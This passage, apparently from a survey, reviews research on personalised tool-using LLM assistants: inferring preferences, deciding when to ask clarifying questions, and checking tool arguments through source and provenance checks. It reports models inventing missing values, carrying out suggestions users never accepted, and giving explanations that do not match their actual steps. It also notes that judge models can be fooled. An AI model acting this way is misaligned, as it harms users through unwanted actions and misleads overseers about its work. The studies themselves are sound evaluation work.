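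In *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested only how well models apply preferences they are given. Their test, ETAPP, combines 50 instructions with 16 invented users to make 800 cases, and the model receives each user's preferences in writing. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 5. Among the models tested, which are now old, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest for personalisation, at 3.78, so even a model given the user's preferences doesn't always use them well. No model scored above 1.87 for proactivity, which means taking useful steps the user didn't ask for, such as checking their recent workouts before recommending a meal.

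### Generate, verify and refine

PRefine doesn't keep a collection of records. It keeps one short description of the user's preferences and updates it after each session in three steps:

1. Generate. A model reads the current description, the latest session and that session's tool calls, then proposes a new description.
2. Verify. The model checks the proposal against the whole history so far. The description needs enough evidence, has to apply beyond a single choice, has to be specific enough to guide a decision, and has to fit the user's behaviour over time.
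3. Refine. If the proposal fails, the model rewrites it using the feedback from the check and tries again, up to five times.

In one of the paper's examples, the user rents a compact car in the seventh session, and the generator proposes that the user "prefers compact cars". The verifier rejects this because it is based on one session and only repeats the value from the call. The generator's next proposal, "prefers budget-friendly options", also fits the earlier bookings, so it passes. When the user later asks for a flight, the model uses that description to choose economy.

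The verifier can also be too lenient. In another example, the user first searches for films with an average rating of 6. After two rejections, the verifier accepts, based on that one search, that the user is content with modest options. The user then checks the weather in San Francisco, and the verifier accepts a description of someone who prioritises films but also uses other services, which doesn't help in booking a flight. The description becomes useful only in the third session, when the user rents a compact car and finds a cheap restaurant.

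PRefine raised the average score on requests without context from 35.3% to 60.6%, and GPT-5's from 40.7% to 66.2%. Most of the gain came on recall and induction. On transfer, which requires the most inference, the average rose from 17.5% to 32.3%. PRefine's descriptions are short, averaging 26 tokens.

Even that smaller gain depends on which model writes the descriptions. The 32.3% comes from descriptions written by GPT-OSS-20B. With Gemma 4 12B's descriptions, the transfer average was 19.8%, and three of the five models did worse than they had with the full history.

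To find out which step mattered, the researchers removed parts of the loop and tested three of the models again. On requests without context, the results were:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.7% |
| Generate only | 21.5% |
| Generate, then refine five times without verifying | 13.4% |
| All three steps, with one round of refinement | 55.7% |
| All three steps, with up to five rounds | 57.9% |

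Refining the descriptions without verifying them made them worse. With verification, a single round brought nearly all of the gain, and allowing ten rounds was no better than allowing five. Some of the benefit may come from processing the whole history again, because the verifier gets all of it while the generator gets only the current description and the latest session. Giving the generator the whole history too would show how much the check itself contributes.

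The researchers also compared each final description with the preferences it was meant to capture. The description matched at least one preference for 82.8% of histories and contradicted them for the rest. Average F1 was 62.9% with the matching descriptions and 52.1% with the contradictory ones. The second figure is surprisingly high, because a wrong description should mislead the model. Unless those histories were easier, part of PRefine's advantage comes from something other than identifying the right preference.

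In a final experiment, Yoon and colleagues added seven tools that did not appear in any history, including ones for campsites and ski passes. Using its existing descriptions of users, PRefine scored 43.7% with Qwen3-8B and 66.7% with GPT-OSS-20B on requests without context. LangMem scored slightly lower, at 41.0% and 66.0%. LangMem also maintains a user profile, so the result supports summarising users over storing separate records more than it supports PRefine in particular.

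### Evidence that points both ways

Most people's histories contain choices that don't fit the pattern. Yoon and colleagues measure this with an interference score, which uses the number of choices that support the preference (*R*), conflict with it (*C*), or have nothing to do with it (*U*):

I = (4C + 0.25U) / (R + 4C + 0.25U)

Suppose Omar has made six thrifty choices, two expensive ones and four that didn't involve money. The score is:

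I = (4 × 2 + 0.25 × 4) / (6 + 4 × 2 + 0.25 × 4) = 9 / 15 = 0.6

Without the two expensive choices, it would be 1/7, or about 0.14. A conflicting choice counts 16 times as much as an unrelated one because it suggests a different answer, while an unrelated choice mainly adds clutter. The researchers picked these weights themselves, but the proportions were nearly the same when they later estimated how each kind of evidence affected scores with the full history.

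Every method did worse on the fifth of cases with the most interference than on the fifth with the least. On transfer cases with at least one conflicting choice, PRefine scored best at 17.4%, compared with 12.3% for the full history and 8.6% for A-Mem. Even PRefine would get Omar's flight class wrong far more often than right.

### When the majority is wrong

The interference score doesn't account for when or why Omar made each choice. MPT doesn't need this information because it assumes that each request depends on one unchanging preference, and that the choices supporting that preference always outnumber those that conflict with it. So when a history contains evidence for two opposite preferences, the one with more supporting choices is correct by definition.

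An assistant can infer the wrong preference when a past choice reflects somebody else's taste. Omar might book business class for his elderly father, and the record of that call would look like evidence that Omar likes comfort. Shared accounts have the same problem on a larger scale. MPT builds its conflicting histories rather like shared accounts, by merging sessions from users with opposite tastes, and the expected answer is always the taste of whoever has more relevant choices on record. On a real shared account, counting choices gives the wrong answer when the person with fewer relevant choices asks for a flight. The assistant needs to record who each booking was for and who asked for it.

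Tastes also change. Suppose Omar flew economy 12 times, started a better-paid job in September, and has flown business class four times since. An assistant that follows the majority of his bookings would keep choosing economy until his thirteenth business-class flight. One that follows his latest bookings would switch much sooner, but it would also mistake an exception for a change if Omar flew business class only to and from his honeymoon. After two business-class flights, his list of bookings looks the same whether the reason is the new job or the honeymoon. The assistant may be able to tell which it is only from what Omar said at the time or what he books next.

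In *PEToolLLM*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested changing tastes with PEToolBench, which has 12,000 requests and 7,454 tools. The model must choose the tool a user prefers from several with the same function, such as Google Scholar over a general search engine. GPT-4o chose correctly 53.7% of the time when the history contained only tools the user liked. Its accuracy fell to 45.7% when the history also contained disliked tools and the user had rated each one, and to 33.6% when the only clue was that the user preferred the more recent tools. GPT-4o filled in the values correctly about 80% of the time in all three versions, so the difficulty was judging the user's taste.

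The researchers trained a model on 9,000 similar examples, and it scored 80.8% on the version with changing tastes. But in this dataset the newer choice is always the preferred one, so the model may only have learned to favour recent choices. If so, on real histories it would mistake a one-off event such as a honeymoon for a new habit.

More evidence helps to distinguish a one-off exception from a change in preference. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test from Meta and two universities, builds profiles of 200 synthetic users from over a million real social media interactions. An explicit action, such as a like, adds 1 point to a possible preference, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, adds half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence. A short-term interest, such as planning a trip, needs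 only 3. The researchers treat isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible change.

By this standard, Omar's three bookings would support inferring a short-term interest at most. The thresholds suit social media, where each of these users produced more than 4,000 interactions in 30 days. Few people book 20 flights in a year, so a travel assistant that applied the same standard would rarely infer anything. A travel assistant therefore has to either act on weak evidence or check with the user.

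MPT also simplifies by assuming that a single preference settles each request. A thrifty user who hates early mornings may pay more to avoid a 5 a.m. flight. A PRefine description can mention both tastes, but the researchers didn't test whether models can choose between them. People can also be thrifty about some things but not others, for instance by staying in cheap hotels so they can afford expensive meals.

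The main source of MPT's cost-related sessions doesn't identify users, so the researchers created thrifty users by grouping sessions in which someone chose a cheap option. The test therefore assumes that people who rent compact cars also fly economy. The 19 annotators agreed that both choices express thrift, but that doesn't show that the same people make both. MPT measures whether a model makes the inference the researchers intended. Finding out how often that inference is true would require real people's booking histories.

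A model could also do well on the cost-related transfer cases without learning anything about the user. Of the 634 cases whose answer reflects a preference for low or high cost, 590 call for the cheap option, so always choosing it would be right 93% of the time. Low transfer scores suggest that models weren't consistently doing this. Still, testing an assistant on extravagant users as well as thrifty ones would better show whether it has understood the user.

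### True preferences in the wrong place

An assistant can apply a user's real preference too widely. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models accurate memories from users' personal lives, then asked for tool calls in work tasks where those memories were irrelevant. In one example, a user who likes to skim novels needs to merge a large product catalogue. With that memory in its prompt, the model may choose a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

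The test has 105 scenarios and covers traits such as thrift, impatience and comfort with risk. The researchers measured the share of important arguments that changed from the model's original choice to a worse one. That share was 38% to 83%, depending on the model, when the memories showed one of these traits, and 5% to 12% when they were neutral. All eight models showed the effect, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

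These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had another model revise each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. When they moved the memories to different scenarios so that the wording no longer matched the tool's options, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Real tools are also at risk, not just invented ones. Software flagged 608 of 6,062 real tools as vulnerable, and the researchers produced the effect in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried.

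As with Alice's lunches at Rosa's, memory systems often dropped the context, so a story about impatience in one part of life became a general instruction to be quick. PRefine deliberately drops context too. "Prefers budget-friendly options" can guide a flight booking because it no longer mentions cars or restaurants, but it could also lead an assistant to choose the cheapest backup service for Omar's business. MPT gives little idea of how often this would happen, since at most 117 of its 4,695 cases test whether an assistant leaves an argument empty when the history shows no relevant preference.

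Personal details can also make written answers worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a user profile. When people asked for advice, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options that would be useful to them when it had no profile and 34% when it had one. Profiles also made models more likely to bring up irrelevant personal details and to side with the user.

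When the model was told to consider first whether it needed the profile, it dropped most of the irrelevant details but recovered few of the missing options. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16% to 91%, while its share of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%. Missing options would be even harder to notice in a tool call. If an assistant adds `price_range: cheap` to a hotel search, Omar won't see the much better room that costs £5 more.

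Researchers disagree about whether memory always makes this worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that adding a memory system increased inappropriate personalisation in every model it tested. Jiang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model and was sometimes reversed. A developer can measure the effect by running the same requests with and without the user's preferences, including requests where those preferences should make no difference.

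### Which inferences users accept

People may object to an inference even when it is correct. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their own conversations. The participants rated 215 inferences and considered 77% of them accurate, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. They were more curious than upset, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

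Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Participants also saw little use in 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate. One participant agreed with the model's inference about how she planned things but couldn't see why it would need that information.

Many of the mistakes resembled ones a booking assistant could make. In one case, the model inferred a habit from a single request, and the participant wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Other mistaken inferences came from a pasted job description, a brainstorming session for a course, and another person's use of the same account. In each case, the model treated text from the user's account as evidence about the user.

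Comfort also depended on how the inference would be used. It averaged 3.75 when ChatGPT's maker would use the inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to take actions for the user. The last figure is the most relevant to tool calls, but it may not apply to an assistant that people already trust, because the question combined taking action with sharing information outside the platform. About half of the participants also found such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertisers, while those who considered them separately wanted to approve each action. The group was small and unusually familiar with AI, so the ratings are only an early indication.

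Yoon and colleagues recommend letting users read and correct the description that PRefine keeps. Omar could easily read "prefers budget-friendly options", but he would have trouble telling where it came from. Participants in the ChatGPT study could see the messages behind each inference and used them to decide what to correct and what to keep private. If Omar could see that his description was based partly on a compact car, he could explain that the streets were narrow.

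## Recognising a gap and deciding whether to ask

Bob's assistant has worked out that his mother's favourite restaurant is Rosa's, but the directory lists two branches. The only clue is an old message in which Alice mentions Mill Road. This makes the Mill Road branch more likely, but she may have mentioned the road for some other reason. The assistant has four options:

- Look further, for instance in Alice's other messages.
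- Ask Bob which branch he means.
- Act on the best guess and call Mill Road.
- Decline to call, and explain what is missing.

In most assistants, the model makes this choice implicitly when it starts writing either a tool call or a reply. Some systems make the choice a separate step. For example, *NaviAgent* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a planning model to choose between answering, asking the user, finding suitable tools and running them.

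More than one of these options can be right. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives credit to an assistant that asks for a missing value, uses a reasonable default, infers the value correctly or explains what is missing. An assistant fails if it invents a value, infers a wrong one, or assumes something critical without mentioning it. Under these rules, calling Mill Road is acceptable if the guess is right and the assistant tells Bob what it assumed.

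### Why models miss the gap

A model can only weigh these options if it notices that a value is missing. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants a translation of "my name" but doesn't give the name. The model passes the words "my name" to the translation tool. The tool requires text, and "my name" is text, so the call looks complete. Any required field can lead a model to fill in a plausible value in this way. Similarly, models in Mem2ActBench often invented a preference instead of using the tool's default.

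The Fail-TaLMs test uses 906 working tools in 21 categories. GPT-4o wrote 575 complete requests, which people checked. The researchers then removed essential details by hand to make 599 incomplete requests. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" Each model had to state whether the request contained enough information, and either "no" or "I don't know" counted as noticing the gap. In a second round, the models could also ask a person for help.

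| | Noticed the gap | Solved without help | Asked when allowed | Solved when allowed to ask | Solved complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 31% | 61% | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 36% | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| Qwen 72B | 8% | 40% | 29% | 48% | 54% |

Being able to ask for missing information made up for most of the drop in Claude's success rate on incomplete requests. The rate was 36 points lower than on complete requests when Claude couldn't ask, but only 6 points lower when it could.

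GPT-4o reported a gap in only 18% of the incomplete requests, but it asked for help in 58% of them when given a way to ask. Whether a model reports missing information is therefore a poor guide to whether it will ask for it. Treviño and colleagues presented the person as another tool, so the model could ask for help with an ordinary tool call. A developer could easily set this up too.

Models solved about a third of the incomplete requests without help, possibly because some of their guesses were conventional. Asked "How is the stock performance today?", a model might assume the user means the S&P 500, the best-known index of American shares. The scoring may also have been lenient. GPT-4o judged each answer from the request, the tools' output and the final response. Unless its prompt also identified the missing detail, it could have accepted a weather report for the wrong city.

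*ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) uses the term "premature tool calls" for calls a model makes before the user has given the necessary details. For example, when a user said "I want to create an event", the model would create one with an invented time. Premature calls accounted for 27% of GPT-3.5's failed turns and 32% of GPT-4's. The models kept inventing values even after one caused an error.

Farn and Shin considered invented values harmless in a search but not in a tool that changes something. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the damage. A user wants to add a company to a stock watchlist without naming the company, and the model adds Apple. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the model adds it, but Apple stays on the list.

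Recent models differ widely. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, used 200 BFCL conversations in which the user leaves out a required value and supplies it a turn later. They compared how often each model asked for information with how often it passed BFCL's own scoring:

| | Asked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 45.5% |
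| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 24.0% | 38.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% |

The model that asked least had by far the highest score. BFCL's scoring skips the turn in which the model should have asked, and the user then supplies the value whether or not the model asked. A model can therefore call the tool with a placeholder such as `my_token`, call it again with the real value, and still pass. A real user would not always get the chance to correct the first call.

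xLAM-2-70b is a model trained specially for tool calls, and the other specialised models also asked in fewer than 40% of conversations. Training that rewards making calls may therefore discourage questions. The percentages are approximate, because software identified questions by key phrases and gave credit for a question anywhere in the conversation.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

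### When a question is worth its cost

Once the assistant has noticed the gap, its decision depends on three numbers:

- *p*, the probability that its best guess is right
- *L*, the cost to the user of a wrong call
- *c*, the cost to the user of answering a question

Acting on the guess costs (1 − p)L on average, because the user only suffers the loss if the guess is wrong. Asking costs c. The assistant should therefore ask when:

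(1 − p)L > c

Let c = 1, so that losses are measured in questions, and let p = 0.9. If a mistaken phone call is as bad as answering five questions, L = 5 and the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. That is less than 1, so the assistant should make the call. If a wrong non-refundable booking is as bad as answering 60 questions, the expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6, so the assistant should ask. Rearranging the rule gives the confidence needed to act without asking, 1 − c/L, which is 80% for the phone call and 98.3% for the booking.

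The assistant can also look further. Suppose another search costs 0.5, mainly in delay, and raises the average chance of a correct guess from 90% to 99.5%. The expected costs are then:

| | Phone call (L = 5) | Non-refundable booking (L = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the guess | 0.5 | 6 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Search again, then act | 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.525 | 0.5 + 0.005 × 60 = 0.8 |

The search isn't quite worth the delay for the phone call, but it is the best option for the booking. If the search carried a penalty of 0.8 instead, asking would be better. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tool use in general, comparing how much a call improves the result with the penalty for making it.

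The harm from declining to make a tool call is whatever the user loses because nothing happens. Declining is often the best option when the assistant can't reach the user and the task can wait. If Omar is on a plane and the fare is valid until tomorrow, the assistant should wait to book until he lands.

The rule assumes that p is *calibrated*, meaning that guesses the assistant rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, the phone call has an expected cost of 1.5 and the assistant should have asked. Calibration is harder to check for actions where a mistake is serious. A developer would need many hundreds of cases to tell whether an assistant is right 98% or 99% of the time, and for the booking that difference decides whether it should ask. Researchers are also looking inside the model for signs that a guess is right, which might give better estimates than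 the model's stated confidence.

The rule also assumes that the user's answer is correct. Nadia certainly knows her new address, but Bob may have no idea which branch his mother prefers. If the user is right with probability *a*, asking costs c + (1 − a)L, and the rule becomes:

(a − p)L > c

If Bob is no more likely to be right than the assistant, the question isn't worth asking, however serious a mistake would be. The assistant might do better to suggest that Bob check with Alice.

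### Choosing questions by their value

In practice, an assistant may have several possible values and several questions it could ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate the numbers. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, imagines the possible answers to each question, and estimates the probabilities again after each answer. The value of a question *q* is:

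VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here V(b) is the expected result of the best action under the model's current beliefs *b*, and V(b_y) is the same quantity after answer *y*. The sum covers all possible answers. The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds c. The simpler rule is the special case in which the answer is certain to reveal the right value. The question is then worth (1 − p)L, the expected loss it removes.

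The researchers tested this on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, shopping from a vague request and choosing a flight. In the flight test, the model received five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer, much as Omar's assistant does. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons were demanding because the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each task and cost, which a developer often can't do in advance.

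The method did less well when the penalty for each question was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing tasks, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, below the best alternative's 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0, so the penalties for its questions outweighed their benefit. The probabilities the method relied on were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases.

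Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, also accounts for corrections the user may make after the assistant acts. When corrections are easy to make, L is small, and REVOIR often estimated that asking would bring no benefit. On a household planning test where the assistant could not rely on later corrections, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. Always asking should provide at least as much information, so some of REVOIR's advantage probably comes from scoring several candidate actions against what the user might want.

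An older approach is to ask the question that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this approach to tool use. Both research teams object that a question can reduce uncertainty without improving the result. If the two branches of Rosa's shared a phone line, asking Bob which one he meant would remove the uncertainty about the branch, but the assistant would dial the same number either way.

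### Open questions, choices and confirmations

The wording of a question affects how much effort it takes to answer and how likely the answer is to be right. An assistant can ask an open question, such as "Which restaurant does your mom like?", even if it has no candidates, but the user then has to remember the restaurant, which may be what they wanted the assistant's help with.

"Do you mean Rosa's on Mill Road or Rosa's in Station Square?" takes only a word or two to answer, but the right value may not be among the options. If Alice now prefers the Golden Dragon, the question could lead Bob to pick one of two wrong numbers. Adding "or somewhere else?" would help.

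A confirmation, such as "Shall I call Rosa's on Mill Road?", takes the least effort and shows Bob exactly what the assistant is about to do. It suits a strong guess, because at p = 0.9 one question is enough nine times out of ten. It is a poor choice when several values are equally likely. With four, confirming them one at a time takes 2.25 questions on average, while offering them as a list takes one.

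Dong and colleagues used only questions with a fixed set of answers because the model has to simulate every answer, not because they had found that users prefer such questions.

Users often leave out several values at once. *HammerBench*, a test of phone assistants, reports that 76% of the requests in its logs were shorter than ten tokens (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). A request such as "Do you still have tickets for the train?" leaves out the departure station, the destination, the date and the type of seat. The assistant can ask for these one at a time or all together. Some users answer only one of several questions, while others volunteer details before being asked. HammerBench includes all these patterns, so the assistant has to keep track of which values it still needs.

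Asking can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, but people also spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. If the assistant asks Omar about his flight class and then enters the wrong one, he may be less likely to notice than if it had never asked. When deciding whether to ask, an assistant should therefore consider the mistakes a question could make users miss, as well as the time it takes to answer.

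### Asking too little and asking too much

Assistants used to ask very few questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants leave people in control, gave models an average score of 24.2% for asking clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored below 10%, but four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

As models ask more questions, researchers have also started to measure needless ones. *LHAW* (2026), which deliberately removes information from long tasks, penalises agents for repeating a question or asking about something the task already states. It also checks whether the questions improved the result enough to justify their number.

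In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) score each question by how much effort it takes the user. Every question gets 1 point, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable because the assistant can look it up, but asking whether they would accept a particular replacement is not. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions and judged that one took more effort, that conversation also had the higher score in 75% of cases.

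In tests on shopping and customer-service tasks, where simulated users gave details only when asked, eight models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session when there was no limit. Limits of one, two or three questions cut the total cost of questions by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. That would be a good trade for someone buying a T-shirt, but for someone booking a non-refundable flight, a few extra failures could easily outweigh the questions saved. The cost rule allows for this difference, unlike a uniform limit.

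Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the cost by a further 13%, with little effect on the task score. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much from asking, per unit of cost, as any other model. Models that asked more often didn't necessarily gain more.

*π-Bench* (2026) looks at what happens to needs that users don't mention at first, such as a preferred file format or a budget. It has 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, with 524 unstated needs in total. The agent can meet a need without being told, ask about it, or do neither, in which case the user has to spell it out. (The paper labels needs that the agent asked about as "inferred".) The results for four of the nine models were:

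| | Met without being told | Asked about | User had to spell out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 11% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 8% | 47% |

Each of the nine models asked about only 8% to 12% of needs. Of the needs they hadn't met themselves, they asked about 15% to 28% and left the user to bring up the rest. The agent may have overlooked those remaining needs or guessed them wrong, and the figures don't separate these two failures.

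In π-Bench, the simulated user eventually mentions every need, so an agent can recover from its omissions. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score for meeting needs or asking about them unprompted, at 43%, but its finished work satisfied 62% of the requirements, a middling result. Real users may not notice an omission until they have sent a document or paid for a hotel.

Access to past sessions helped agents meet more needs themselves. Removing earlier sessions that a task depended on reduced the share of needs that GPT-5.4 met or asked about from 78.5% to 64.9%, and the average drop across three models was 9.5 points. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, again because the user supplied what was missing.

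### Should assistants infer more or ask more?

The case for inferring more is that people use assistants to save effort. A user who has to specify every detail might as well do the task themselves. FamilyTool takes this view, and π-Bench shows that current models can meet about half of users' unstated needs without asking. Assistants could avoid many of the remaining questions by finding the answer in an earlier message or another tool.

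People who want assistants to ask more questions worry mainly about errors that go unnoticed. Omar will notice a needless question immediately, but he may not discover a wrong flight class until he boards. User complaints will therefore tend to push developers to make assistants ask less, even when the hidden errors do more harm. In Fail-TaLMs, being able to ask nearly doubled Claude's success rate on incomplete requests.

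Some of this disagreement arises because each side has different tasks in mind. Much of the work in π-Bench produces documents, which users can correct in draft. ToolTalk includes tools that send emails and delete alarms, and users may not be able to undo a wrong call. The cost rule supports inferring in the first case and asking in the second. An assistant should generally infer a value when the user will see it before it has any effect, and otherwise ask unless it has very strong evidence.

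Models seem to follow a clear rule to get consent more reliably than they notice missing values for themselves. Zhao and colleagues also examined customer-service tests where a written policy requires the customer's explicit consent before any database change. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro obtained consent for at least 97% of their changes. GPT-5.4 did so every time, although it had asked for information in only 44% of the conversations with a missing value. Some smaller models were much less reliable, and Qwen3-8B obtained consent for only about a quarter of its changes. Consent also offers limited protection if the user agrees without checking the value.

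### Suggestions the user never accepted

An assistant can also mistake its own suggestion for something the user agreed to. Suppose it once offered to call the Mill Road branch whenever Bob mentioned his mom's restaurant, and Bob changed the subject. If the memory store records the offer as an agreement, the assistant won't notice a gap the next time he asks.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with 160 scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant offers to turn down future sales pitches without checking with the user, who either accepts or ignores the offer, depending on the version. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should turn it down if the user accepted the offer and ask the user if they ignored it.

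Four small models, each combined with several memory systems, handled both versions correctly in at most 23% of pairs. With the whole conversation history in the prompt, they did so in only 3% to 14%, so the main problem wasn't the memory system losing the user's reply. On pairs where the user had accepted an offer only for certain situations, the best result was 43%.

Better recall can make the problem worse. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's suggestions to one memory system, a Qwen model carried out 53% of the ignored suggestions, up from 26%. They also found that two existing personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored suggestions they saved as confirmed information or facts about the user.

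The researchers' remedy is a separate list of arrangements that records who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it and when it applies. Software checks the list before any action with real consequences. With the full history available, the remedy raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13% to 49% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

Real conversations are often less clear than these scenarios. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations, users ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly. The agents in Chen and colleagues' tests responded in much the same way to ignored and implicitly accepted proposals. An assistant that required an explicit yes every time would keep asking about things users thought they had settled. It could instead treat implicit acceptance as evidence that raises p. That might be enough to justify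 a phone call to Rosa's but not a non-refundable booking.

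## Checking values before the call and training models to fill them

Suppose Bob's assistant has decided to act and has written a phone number into a call to `call_phone`. Before running the call, the application's code has one last chance to stop a wrong number. Three checks are possible, from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| What the model wrote | Schema validation | Source check | Path check |
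|---|---|---|---|
| "Rosa's" instead of a number | Stops it | – | – |
| A well-formed number that the model invented | Lets it through | Stops it | – |
| The number of Bob's father's favourite restaurant | Lets it through | Lets it through | Stops it |
| The number of Luigi's, which Alice used to like | Lets it through | Lets it through | Stops it if the check looks for newer records |

Schema validation is ordinary code. The simple schema for `call_phone` would accept "Rosa's", because any string is valid, but a developer can add a pattern that requires a plus sign followed by digits.

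A *source check* looks for where a value came from, such as the request, a stored fact or a tool's result. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a guard that labels a call as misaligned if any value, such as an invented phone number, lacks supporting evidence in the context.

Code can do part of this without a language model. In *DREAMS* (2025), a system that runs materials simulations, the model must name the record each value came from. Code confirms that the record exists and contains exactly that value. A *judge*, a language model that assesses another model's output, then reads the stated reason for each value and checks whether the values fit together. For Bob's call, the model would point to the `phone` field of a directory result, and the code would also catch a dropped digit.

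Like other text matching, this comparison would reject a sound inference, such as economy class for Omar. It would also reject a converted date unless the code repeated the calculation.

The check in *DREAMS* also examines only the current call, not the steps that led to it. If the assistant looked up the restaurant that Bob's father likes and copied its number correctly, the number would match the restaurant's record.

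### Recording the path

To catch the father's restaurant, the application has to keep a record of how the assistant reached the number. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the tool, its schema, the arguments, the result and whatever later used that result. For Bob's request, the path could look like this:

| Fact | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The speaker is Bob | The login on his phone |
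| Bob's mother is Alice | The `mother` link in the family's records |
| Alice prefers Rosa's on Mill Road | A message she sent in November |
| The number is +442079460123 | The first result of the directory search |

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) presents AuthorityFlow, which works backwards from a value to a path like this. It identifies the smallest set of facts needed to derive the value, including intermediate facts, and finds the original text that supports each one. The paper's aim is to stop attackers from planting false values. Because AuthorityFlow requires the intermediate facts, a number can't pass merely by appearing somewhere in the context. The same requirement should rule out the father's restaurant, since nothing shows that Bob's mother likes it.

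Code can do much of the rechecking of a path. It can confirm that each link exists, that each step starts where the last one ended, and that no newer record replaces the one the assistant used. But matching "mom" to `mother` takes a language model or a list of synonyms.

A path is easiest to check when software followed it, as in KGETool's graph searches, because the search is a record of the steps. If the model reads a whole profile and writes a number, there is no such record. When asked afterwards how it got the number, the model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what happened.

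### When another model does the checking

Developers often leave these checks to a judge. Ma and colleagues tested seven judges and found that they mostly look for text that states the value. The researchers set each judge to accept 80% of all correct values. On two multi-step tests, the judges accepted correct values 23 to 36 percentage points less often when the conversation they were shown didn't include the value.

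One cause was that the judges received only the first 1,000 characters of each tool result. In another test, where the researchers cut nothing and the schema stated every default, the judges still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than values in the request.

The researchers measured how well each judge separated right values from wrong ones using the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Take one right value and one wrong value at random:

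AUC = P(the right value scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose three right values score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong values score 0.6 and 0.2. The right value scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong value, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Ma and colleagues hid the source of a correct value beyond the 1,000-character limit and left a wrong value in view. The AUC of the four judges they tested fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

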